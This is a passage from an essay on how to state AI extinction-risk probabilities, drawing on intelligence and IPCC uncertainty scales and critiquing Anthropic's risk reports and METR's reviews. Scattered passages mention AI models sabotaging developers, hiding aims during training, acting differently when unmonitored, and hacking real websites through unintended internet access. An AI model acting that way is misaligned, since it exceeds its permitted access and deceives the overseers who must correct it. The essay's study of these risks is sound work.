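Obama also needed to know how good the evidence was, and confidence levels are meant to convey that. The National Intelligence Council, which writes estimates on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies, has explained its levels to readers since about 2005. In the version Marchio reproduces, high confidence generally means good information or a question that allows a solid judgment. Moderate confidence means credible but insufficient information, and low confidence means questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated information.

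Directive 203 requires no such definitions. A National Intelligence University paper, released by ODNI in 2024 but with information dating from 2019, attributes years of confusion to that omission. Most agencies used the same three confidence levels but applied different criteria. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an enemy was deceiving them. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Senior readers kept asking what the levels meant, especially when a likelihood and a confidence level appeared together, so ODNI banned the combination in 2015. The paper found that the confusion continued.

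The paper's main criticism is that the two ratings can't be fully separated, because the same evidence determines both. In its example of two imaginary countries, an analyst could sensibly say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow". But the paper calls it nonsensical to say that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade and then give that judgment low confidence.

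If we treat confidence as resilience, meaning how little a credence is likely to move, we can see why. Suppose an analyst with credence *p* will learn the truth tomorrow. With probability *p* her credence will rise by 1 − *p*, and with probability 1 − *p* it will fall by *p*. The expected size of the change is

$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p).$$

Less complete evidence would move her less on average. The most she can expect to move is 50 points if she starts at 50%, but only about 6 if she starts at 97%. Somebody who says she is almost certain is therefore implying that new evidence probably won't change her mind much.

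The same limit applies to very small probabilities, but it is misleading there. A researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 1% can expect her estimate to move by at most 2 percentage points, which sounds very stable. Yet one good argument could still move it to 0.01% or 10%, and the right policy might be quite different at each. For small risks, saying how many times higher or lower the estimate could go is more useful than calling it "high confidence".

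The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows how confidence levels can mislead the public. In 2021, four US agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged with low confidence that the first human infection had most likely come from an animal. Another agency judged with moderate confidence that a laboratory incident was the most likely cause. In January 2025 the CIA announced, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one.

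A reader who takes "low confidence" to mean "low probability" will think the CIA considered a laboratory origin unlikely, when it had judged that origin more likely, and one who ignores the phrase will think the CIA was nearly certain. Both the 2021 summary and the CIA's announcement combined a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence, which Directive 203 forbids in analysts' reports. They also omitted how much more likely one origin was than the other, so the CIA's probability for a laboratory origin could have been 51% or 80%.

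The CIA could have avoided both misreadings by writing something like "We think there is a 55% chance that the pandemic began with research. Our evidence is thin, and seeing the laboratory's records could easily move our estimate to 20% or 90%." The figures are illustrative, but few readers would mistake the second sentence for a claim that a research-related origin is unlikely.

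## What can be learned from the IPCC's two scales?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) recruits scientists to assess the published research on climate change. They use one scale for likelihood, meaning how probable an outcome is, and another for confidence, meaning how well supported a finding is. They regularly put a likelihood term and a confidence level in the same sentence, which US analysts are not allowed to do. An AI researcher who gives only a bare "10%" reports how probable an outcome is but not how well supported that estimate is.

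### Numbers on vague claims

The IPCC used to mix the two scales. According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), the IPCC's first guidance for all authors, in 2000, gave each confidence level a range of probabilities, such as 33% to 67% for "medium confidence". In the 2007 report, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct.

Authors could therefore attach a probability to almost any sentence, including ones that nobody could check. One "high confidence" finding in 2007 was that Central and Eastern Europe would face greater health risks from heatwaves, slower forest growth and more frequent peatland fires. It specified neither a date nor an amount of warming. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies that reviewed the IPCC in 2010, said that a claim this imprecise might well have an 80% chance of being true under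 *some* set of circumstances.

Another "high confidence" finding was that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020". It relied on a small number of unpublished studies, and the words "up to" made it almost impossible to refute, since a fall of 2% would also fit. Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" is also almost impossible to refute, because the outcome is worded so vaguely.

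The Council recommended that authors give numerical probabilities only to well-defined outcomes, and only when they have enough evidence. IPCC's *Annex A* (2010) explains that, in response, the new guidance kept the names of the confidence levels but removed their numbers, so that readers would not take "high confidence" to mean an 80% chance.

The Council also doubted that authors needed both scales. Someone could have very high confidence that a pair of fair dice is extremely unlikely to show two sixes, but it would be simpler to say that two sixes are extremely unlikely. The simpler statement is enough for dice because nobody questions where the probability comes from, whereas most of the disagreement about AI is over the basis for the number.

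### How an author team rates a finding

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the new rules. A team first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is strongest when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion. The team then rates the agreement as low, medium or high.

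The team uses these two ratings to choose a confidence level, from very low to very high. More evidence and more agreement should generally raise the level, but there is no formula, so two teams could choose different levels for the same pair of ratings. Teams should report low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and explain why they are including them.

What the team can say next depends on how much it knows.

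| What the team knows | What it reports |
|---|---|
| The process is poorly understood or impossible to measure | Evidence and agreement ratings only |
| Whether something will rise or fall, but not by how much | Confidence, if possible |
| The rough size, to within a factor of ten | Confidence, if possible, and any assumptions |
| A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
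| The probability of an event | A likelihood term or number, if confidence is high or very high |
| Probabilities for all the possible values | The whole distribution, including the extremes, if confidence is high or very high |

At every level, the team must also write a "traceable account" of how it judged the evidence and agreement, so readers can follow the reasoning behind the rating.

The likelihood scale has seven standard terms. The three marked with an asterisk are optional extras.

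| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most of the IPCC's likelihood bands overlap, unlike the American bands. A 3% risk can correctly be called "unlikely", "very unlikely" or "extremely unlikely", but a reader who sees "unlikely" and assumes the middle of the band will think the risk is about 16%.

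The IPCC's likelihood scale has different terms for the 2022 tournament's two medians for extinction by AI, while the British yardstick does not. The experts' 3% is "extremely unlikely" and the superforecasters' 0.38% is "exceptionally unlikely", though the second term also covers a probability of one in a million. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer an exact range or a full distribution to these terms when the team has enough information.

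The IPCC also forbids its authors to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. The same habit causes the excess of 50% answers in surveys.

### One finding, step by step

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation is a system of ocean currents that carries warm water north. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) quotes an IPCC finding that this circulation is "very unlikely" to undergo an abrupt transition or collapse in the twenty-first century "for the scenarios considered (high confidence)".

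To reach a finding like this, a team first has to specify the outcome (here, an abrupt transition or collapse), the time horizon (the end of the century) and the condition (that the world follows one of the scenarios the team looked at). The team then examines the evidence, which for an ocean current might include climate models, measurements at sea and traces of past climates. If these independently support the same conclusion and specialists mostly accept it, the team can assign high confidence. The team may give a likelihood, in this case a probability of no more than 10%, only after it has assigned high confidence.

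If specialists had disagreed sharply about what the models showed, the team might have had to report only "medium evidence, low agreement", without telling readers how probable a collapse was.

The finding's "very unlikely" covers both 0.1% and 9%, and a country that would suffer badly from a collapse might prepare for a 9% risk but not a 0.1% one. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) points out that readers of a similar sentence in the 2007 report may disagree about what counts as a "large abrupt transition", even if they all understand "very unlikely" in the same way.

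IPCC authors don't always follow the rules. Kause and colleagues quote another IPCC sentence that says average global temperature in 2016–2035 is "very unlikely" to be more than 1.5 °C above its late nineteenth-century level, with *medium* confidence. The IPCC's annex requires more confidence than that for a likelihood term. The guidance note is less clear. One paragraph says a team needn't state its confidence beside a probability if the confidence is high, which suggests the team could give a probability with lower confidence as long as it said so.

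### When the evidence is thin

If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team gives only those two ratings. It should still explain what drives the process and which indicators to watch. If the outcome could go in either direction, it should describe the conditions for each.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest rating causes and effects separately. A team might be very sure what would happen if an ice sheet collapsed but quite unsure whether it will. Similarly, two AI researchers might agree that people would lose control if much more capable systems tried to take it, but disagree about whether such systems would try.

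These rules could leave the worst outcomes out of a report, because those outcomes often have the least evidence. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, explains that the 2007 assessment left out the rapid flow of ice from the polar ice sheets and only noted the omission. A levee built for the high end of the sea-level projections is very different from one built for the middle, so the 2010 guidance encourages teams to report on extreme outcomes, with numbers if possible and descriptions if not.

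The sixth assessment, whose volume on physical science was published in 2021, went further. It gave probabilities for sea-level rise from processes in which there was at least medium confidence. It presented separate projections that included poorly understood ice-sheet processes, with a "storyline" of the physical events that could lead to a much faster rise. It also showed the range of dates by which the sea might reach a given height, which officials often find more useful because they need to know when a sea wall will stop being high enough.

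A storyline lets planners test their defences against a possible event without first agreeing on how probable it is. An AI storyline might describe how a company hands its safety research to AI systems, how those systems come to share a hidden flaw, and what people would notice at each stage. Planners would still have to judge how probable these events are to decide how worried to be, just as they need to judge the probability of a flood to choose between building a sea wall and a hospital. A vivid story can also make an outcome seem more probable than it is.

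The IPCC calls such possibilities "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes". The label is unfortunate, because it covers both outcomes that scientists have judged improbable and outcomes whose probability is not well known. Applying it to human extinction by AI would imply that extinction is improbable, whereas Turner thinks the chance is one in three.

The IPCC has also generally refused to put probabilities on its emissions scenarios, because emissions depend on people's choices, which can change in response to the forecasts. The Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (2000) did not name a "most likely" scenario, despite pressure to do so, on the grounds that this would mislead. Many of the IPCC's projections are therefore conditional, like Jurkovic's coin toss.

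*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* describes criticism that the IPCC still relies too much on probabilities where the evidence doesn't support them, and gives too little information about extremes. These complaints are compatible, because a team can describe a disaster in detail without claiming to know its probability.

### What readers make of the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por tested whether the public understands the likelihood terms. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, and showed them 13 sentences based on the 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors meant. Some saw only the words, some could also click a button to open the IPCC's table, and others saw a numerical range printed beside each term.

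| Term | IPCC's range | Median best estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median best estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without printed numbers, the median estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were the same, so adding "very" apparently made no difference to the typical reader. A quarter of all the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Printing the ranges reduced the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's bands from 53% to 41%, but many people still disagreed with the ranges they were shown.

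The pull towards 50% distorts small probabilities more than large ones. Reading 95% as 86% changes little, but reading 5% as 33% makes a risk look more than six times as large. The wording of the sentences may have caused some of the confusion at the low end, but it probably isn't the main explanation. To get enough low-probability examples, Budescu and colleagues had rewritten some sentences, producing double negatives such as that heatwaves were "very unlikely" *not* to become more frequent. But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

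They also found that people gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a sea-level rise of four metres. The first event was vaguer, though the sentences differed in other ways too. People may see a vague outcome as easier to satisfy. If so, a loosely defined AI disaster may sound more probable than a precise one, even when the speaker uses the same word for both.

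A much larger study followed, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that people in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, Budescu's employer. Only 27% of people interpreted the phrases as the IPCC does, and 40% did when they saw the numbers, according to the Food & Environment Reporting Network's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

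Budescu proposes printing a range beside every term and letting authors narrow it when they know more, as in "likely (65%–75%)". He also proposes redrawing the bands to match ordinary usage and remove the overlaps. In a test, bands derived from Americans' everyday use of the words matched British and Australian respondents' interpretations about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the IPCC's bands. But ordinary usage is vague at the extremes. A "very unlikely" band that matched it would extend well above 10%, and would be even less useful for describing a small risk of extinction.

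Low-probability words also affect what people think of the science. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one experiment, 802 people in Britain read one of four versions of an IPCC projection about global warming of 3 °C and estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree with it.

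| Wording | Average estimate of scientists who agree |
|---|---|
| "Unlikely" to reach 3 °C | 42 |
| "A small probability" of reaching 3 °C | 59 |
| "A 10–33% probability" of reaching 3 °C | 62 |
| "Likely" not to reach 3 °C | 40 |

People apparently hear "unlikely" as disagreement with someone who has made a stronger claim. In another of the experiments, 48% thought a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" disagreed with other scientists, compared with 22% when the scientist said there was "a small possibility" of it. Yet people on average took "unlikely" to mean a slightly higher probability, 24% compared with 19% for "a small possibility".

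The effect on perceived agreement was weaker or absent when the projected change was larger than people expected. Many people would probably find AI causing extinction more surprising than any temperature forecast, so the wording might matter less for extinction estimates. A numerical range avoids the problem in any case, and it produced results close to those for "a small probability".

### What the authors make of them

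The IPCC's own experts also struggle with the scales. In 2018, Kause and colleagues surveyed scientists who were contributing to the sixth assessment. Many of the 346 who opened the survey skipped questions. Among those who answered, 81% of physical scientists (13 of 16) said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. The exact gap is uncertain because so few physical scientists answered.

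The experts then gave the range of probabilities they thought various combinations of terms stood for. Half of their ranges for "likely" with high confidence fell within the official band, compared with only 18% of those for "likely" with medium confidence. The official band is the same in both cases, but lower confidence made the experts' ranges wider and moved them towards 50%. They were treating confidence as part of the probability, which the IPCC had tried to prevent in 2010.

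Most experts also assigned a confidence level to a finding with low agreement and little evidence. Only about 12% declined, although the guidance tells authors to give such a finding only its ratings for evidence and agreement. The survey may have encouraged experts to assign a level by asking for one, but a government asking for a clear answer would encourage it too.

In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood examined three special reports that the IPCC published after its fifth assessment and interviewed IPCC authors. Janzwood found that the distinctions between the scales were still unclear and that authors were increasingly using confidence terms. Kause and colleagues note that some of the authors treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a separate judgment about the quality of a likelihood estimate. Two authors could therefore mean different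 things by the same sentence.

Government delegates approve each report's summary for policymakers sentence by sentence, and some use the scales to argue over its wording. At the 2021 session, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in a statement about human influence on the climate, and to "dominant" because it wasn't one of the IPCC's calibrated terms. *Uncertainty* describes such objections as a way of slowing the proceedings and raising doubts. By contrast, Germany asked why the authors had called one finding "virtually certain" instead of stating it as a fact.

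Despite the complaints, the IPCC used the 2010 guidance again for the sixth assessment. The seventh is under way, and the IPCC (2026) invited experts to review the first draft of its physical science volume between 10 August and 2 October. The IPCC does not seem to have replaced the guidance. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026), which Mastrandrea co-wrote, still builds on the old framework. It proposes basing confidence ratings on systematic reviews, which would make it easier to trace a rating to the studies behind it.

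### Can one AI researcher use the rules?

An IPCC team that followed the guidance strictly would probably publish no probability of human extinction from AI, because the evidence is limited and experts disagree, as the spread of their answers in the 2022 tournament showed. The team would instead report "limited evidence, low agreement", explain what the experts disagreed about, and describe how a disaster might happen.

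The IPCC guidance allows probabilities to be based on formal surveys of experts, but only when confidence in the result is high. AI researchers have answered several such surveys. These are good evidence of the researchers' opinions, but the researchers disagree so much that the surveys are much weaker evidence about the risk.

AI risk also depends heavily on what companies and governments decide. The IPCC's closest match to this is its third working group, which studies ways to cut emissions. In 2007 that group used only the evidence and agreement ratings. Several experts in the 2018 survey thought the scales suited physics better than research on human behaviour, and one asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

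Hubinger may still have been right to give a number. The IPCC restricts probabilities because readers take its findings as the settled view of a field, and they would give a guess in its summary the same authority. Hubinger offered the figure only as one informed person's judgment, and a government that has to decide something now can reasonably ask for such judgments.

An individual researcher can follow many of the other rules alone. They can say what kind of evidence an estimate relies on, such as theoretical arguments or experiments on today's models, and give separate probabilities for a cause and its effect. They can also state established facts without attaching a probability. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in 2026, so nobody needs to estimate the probability that AI systems are capable of such an attack. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest giving both the probability that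 something will happen and the probability that it won't, because people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving.

Agreement is harder for one researcher to rate alone. A researcher can report that colleagues disagree, but people are poor judges of what others believe, as the tournament's most worried participants showed. Someone at a safety-minded company could honestly report "high agreement" after asking only their coworkers. The rating should come from a survey or from a team that has read work from all sides.

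For the same reason, "high confidence" from one researcher isn't the same as "high confidence" from the IPCC. The researcher is grading their own work, whereas an IPCC team has to defend its rating to co-authors and several rounds of outside reviewers.

Review doesn't always prevent errors, though. The 2007 report said there was a "very high" likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. One reviewer noticed that the next sentence said they would only shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by then. Another pointed to research suggesting that some were growing. The claim stayed in and became perhaps the most notorious error in the report. An AI researcher who posts an estimate online may get equally good objections within an hour, but has no more obligation to act on them than the IPCC authors apparently felt.

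The IPCC's guidance also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to figures they have given before. It suggests that team members write down their own estimates before discussing them. AI researchers could do the same before they compare numbers with colleagues or look up Hinton's estimate. A panel later assessing the risk could then start from independent judgments.

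## How should a researcher report a risk probability?

The table shows six ways a researcher could report the same invented estimate of the risk that AI kills everyone.

| Format | Example | What it offers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare number | "15%" | It takes a second to say | Listeners supply their own outcome and date |
| Number with outcome, horizon and condition | "15% that AI kills everyone by September 2036, averaging over what governments might do" | Others can compare it with their own figure | Editors may cut the details |
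| Range | "5% to 30%" | It sounds as rough as it is | It can mean several different things |
| Number with resilience | "15%, but a year's evidence could take me to 5% or 30%" | It separates the estimate from how firm it is | It takes longer to say, and to work out |
| Words only | "very unlikely" | It sounds natural | Readers translate it into very different numbers |
| Scenarios and safeguards, no probability | "Here is how it could happen and what would stop it" | It gives people something to act on | Nobody can weigh it against other risks |

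A bare number works best when the listener can ask a follow-up question. *In partial defence of p(doom)* uses it to sort people quickly. The essay treats "less than 1%" from someone at an AI company as a sign that they probably don't know the arguments, and 80% as a reason to discuss what people in the speaker's job should be doing. The first inference is too hasty, since the typical superforecaster in the 2022 tournament was still below 1% after months of arguing with AI experts. According to the essay, the number isn't very useful between two people who both know the basics, and they should discuss how the world might survive instead.

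The same author gives an estimate of 80% and adds that most of the other 20% comes from the chance that the US government stops everyone from building superintelligence until somebody knows how to do it safely. That extra sentence adds a lot, because another person at 80% might put the remaining 20% on alignment turning out to be easy, and would give a minister very different advice.

A range such as 5% to 30% can mean that the speaker expects their estimate to end up inside it after more research, that their colleagues' estimates fall inside it, or that they refuse to choose a number, so the speaker has to say which. Ranges are clearer for quantities that someone will eventually observe. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote advice on "reasoning transparency" for Open Philanthropy, once gave 10 to 120 years as his 70% confidence interval for the arrival of human-level AI. People can eventually check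 the arrival date against that interval, but no observation will show whether the probability of extinction was between 5% and 30%.

Muehlhauser recommends matching the format to the importance of the claim. Words such as "likely" are enough for a side remark, while a claim that the conclusion depends on may deserve a probability. He cites Open Philanthropy's statement that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". This format compactly gives a lower bound and its robustness.

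Floors don't determine a best estimate, though. Suppose "moderate" means a 70% chance that the figure would still be at least 10% after a thorough investigation, and "high" means a 95% chance that it would still be at least 1%. A coherent person's credence equals the average of the credences they might end up with, so it must be at least

$$0.70 \times 10\% + 0.25 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 0\% = 7.25\%.$$

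It could be 8% or 60%. Someone who uses this format should add their best estimate.

### What "above 10% within the next decade" leaves open

Hubinger's figure usually reaches people as "above 10% within the next decade". A listener who wants to use it has to guess:

- What happens. Hubinger's post specified that AI kills all humans, but the phrase often travels without this. Even the full version doesn't settle whether a few thousand survivors would matter, or whether it covers people who use an AI to make a weapon.
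- When the period ends. The next decade could run to September 2036 or to the end of the 2030s. A takeover in 2035 might also kill the last people in 2045.
- What the figure assumes about governments and companies.
- How far above 10% it is.
- Whether it is the speaker's own impression or already takes account of colleagues' views.
- What evidence it relies on, and whether outsiders can see that evidence.
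- How easily it would change, and what would change it.

Suppose a researcher's best estimate is 15%. The following versions are illustrations and don't describe any real person's view. The first uses plain numbers.

> I think there is a 15% chance that AI systems acting against their developers' wishes will kill every human by the end of September 2036. I would say 20% if governments add no further restrictions on AI development and 5% if they do, and I give new restrictions a one in three chance. I rely mainly on theoretical arguments and experiments with today's models. My estimate could easily move to 5% or 30% after a year of new evidence. I haven't adjusted it for what my colleagues think.

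Readers can check that the figures are consistent, since two-thirds of 20% plus one-third of 5% is 15%. Those who are sure that no restrictions are coming can use the 20% figure alone.

An analyst following Directive 203 would use one of its standard terms and put the confidence level in a separate sentence.

> AI systems acting against their developers' wishes are very unlikely (5–20%, Directive 203 scale) to kill every human by the end of September 2036. We have low confidence in this judgment because it relies on theory and on tests of much weaker systems. We assume the computing power available for AI will keep growing at about its current rate. We would raise our estimate if a developer found that a model had hidden its aims throughout training, and lower it if outside researchers learned to detect such deception reliably.

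This version is better than the first at naming signs to watch for, but it replaces 15% with a range whose upper end is four times its lower end.

An IPCC team would probably give only its ratings of evidence and agreement.

> AI systems could kill every human by the end of September 2036 if governments add no further restrictions (limited evidence, low agreement). Experts disagree mainly about whether current training methods will produce systems that seek control. Warning signs include models that behave differently when their inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring them.

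This is the most candid of the three about the evidence, but a minister who reads it can't tell whether it means 0.1% or 50%.

If the IPCC team did attach a likelihood term to 15%, it would be "unlikely", because the IPCC's "very unlikely" stops at 10%. On the US scale, 15% is "very unlikely". A reader who compared the two reports would think the American analysts were less worried, although both groups had the same number in mind. The terms differ even more at 40%, which is "unlikely" for the analysts and "about as likely as not" for the IPCC. Anyone who uses such a term therefore has to name the scale, and should preferably print the range beside the term.

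The plain version seems best for a researcher speaking for themselves. It is too long for an interview, but one sentence can convey most of it: "I'd say 15% that AI kills everyone by late 2036, though that's rough, and a year from now I could be at 5% or 30%."

Muehlhauser also suggests telling readers what kind of support a claim has, such as studies the writer examined carefully, expert opinion the writer can't easily assess, or a general intuition about how the world works. In one of his examples, a writer told readers that a view rested on many undocumented conversations, so the article couldn't be fully convincing. An AI company employee who has seen confidential test results could give a similar warning. Muehlhauser also told readers of his report on consciousness that he had held its key assumptions before he began. A researcher who joined a safety team because they already put the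 risk at 15% could mention that, so that readers don't think the job led to that estimate.

Muehlhauser thinks the most thorough example he gives, a 125-endnote review of a malaria charity, is probably more work than most analysts should do. A few sentences are usually enough for a personal estimate.

### Odds and comparisons for small risks

Percentages work well for risks down to about 1%. Smaller ones are harder to tell apart, since 0.1% and 0.01% look much alike though one is ten times the other. Odds of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are easier to distinguish. But odds are awkward for larger risks (15% is 1 in 6.7), and people can misread them because a bigger second number means a smaller risk. Small risks are safer to compare when the second number stays the same, as in "4 in 1,000" and "30 in 1,000".

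A comparison with something familiar also helps, and coin tosses have the advantage that everyone agrees on the odds.

| Estimate | Percentage | Odds | About as likely as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI by 2100, median AI expert in the 2022 tournament | 3% | 1 in 33 | five heads in a row |
| The same, median superforecaster | 0.38% | 1 in 263 | eight heads in a row |
| AI kills a tenth of humanity within a year, AIRO at its launch | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | thirteen heads in a row |
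| One in a million | 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 | twenty heads in a row |

Comparisons can also distort an estimate, as they seem to have done in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public. A researcher should therefore settle on a number before looking for a comparison.

Decimals make sense when they come from a calculation. Muehlhauser gives the example of David Roodman, who raised his estimate of the chance of an extreme solar storm from 0.33% to 0.70% per decade. Both figures came from a statistical model, and he published a 95% confidence interval of 0.0% to 11.6% with the 0.70% estimate. A person who reaches 0.38% by intuition would do better to say "about 1 in 300".

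### What "very low" means in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe and gives its overall conclusions in words. Anthropic (2025) reviewed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the work of people who relied on it. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covered four threats. It later rated the misalignment risk from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and changed its rating again in August.

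| Report | Threat | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot | Sabotage by AI models | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by AI models | "Very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | Automated research and development | "Very low" |
| February 2026 | Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| February 2026 | New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |
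| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Misalignment | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Misalignment | "low rather than very low" |

Anthropic's February summary gives no probability for any of its four ratings. A reader can't tell whether a plain "very low" is lower than "very low but not negligible", or how high a risk can get and still be rated "very low".

It is also unclear whether "very low" describes the probability of successful sabotage or the risk of catastrophe that sabotage adds. The February report prioritises sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose that chance is 10% without sabotage and 15% with it. A 10% chance of successful sabotage then adds half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. Many people would call that added risk "very low", but few would say the same of a 10% chance that an AI has successfully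 sabotaged its developer.

The nonprofit METR has reviewed several of these judgments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains "very low but not negligible" by quoting Anthropic's claim that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions, but that phrase is also undefined. METR (2026) agreed with the same rating in the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 but found several of the supporting claims weak.

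In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey could not distinguish someone who thought the chance was 49% from someone who thought it was zero.

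Five people first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them, and one never directly answered the question. METR thought that such follow-ups could bias the results, because Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied more risk. It recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage. METR itself relied on outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. (Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but removed nothing from it.)

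METR's suggestion would give "very unlikely" an upper limit of 1%, compared with 10% for the IPCC and 20% for US intelligence analysts. Because METR agreed with "very low" without putting a number on it, the two organisations' estimates could still differ by a factor of a hundred. Similarly, Kent's colleagues could agree on "a serious possibility" with quite different odds in mind.

The August report uses words instead of numbers even inside a calculation. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) explains that the report defines risk as expected harm and splits part of it into the chance of a problem, the harm if it occurs, and the share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The report then judges severe and widespread hidden misalignment to be "very unlikely", and harm from it "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. One reader might take these phrases to mean 15% and 55%, which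 leaves a 6.75% chance of unmitigated harm. Another might read them as 0.5% and 75%, which leaves about 0.13%. Their estimates would differ by a factor of about 50 even though they followed the same argument.

In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the new rating to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not simply to its models becoming more dangerous. More uncertainty can justify raising an estimate. Suppose a company is 95% sure that its safety argument is sound, and it puts the risk at 0.1% if the argument is sound and 5% if it is wrong. Its overall estimate is about 0.35%. If its confidence in the argument falls to 80%, the estimate triples to about 1.1%, even though 0.1% is still the most likely value. A reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell whether the company changed its risk figures or its confidence in the argument. Axios'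 *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) mentions the incidents, but its headline reports only that the risks are rising. A separate confidence level, as in the IPCC's system, would have shown readers the difference.

thezvi agreed that there was enough uncertainty to justify "low", but questioned whether Anthropic would notice a model misbehaving. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic found out only through a later review. thezvi also regretted that nobody had requested an outside review of the August report.

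Hubinger's ">10%" is consistent with his employer's "low". Anthropic was rating its existing models, while Hubinger was talking about anything that AI developers might build in the next ten years.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Researchers may fear that people will stop listening to them if they admit they are unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of this fear. It describes five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some of those who read about unemployment saw only an estimate that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

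| Average score | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain but did not clearly reduce their trust in the number or the writers. The vague caveat lowered trust in the number by one point on a seven-point scale. When van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with unemployment alone, the caveat again reduced trust in the number but not in the source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* found a similar pattern, and advises against replacing a range with a general statement that "there is some uncertainty".

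Later reviews also suggest that communicating uncertainty has little effect on trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies, 23 of which had null results, and found no overall effect on trust in the source.

The results are less reassuring when the uncertainty comes from disagreement among experts, as it largely does with AI. In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) drew on 43 articles and found that telling people about gaps in knowledge raised credibility slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, while telling them about disagreement lowered it slightly, by 0.12. The second effect is small enough that if you picked one person who had read about the disagreement and one who hadn't, the first would give the lower rating only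 about 53% of the time.

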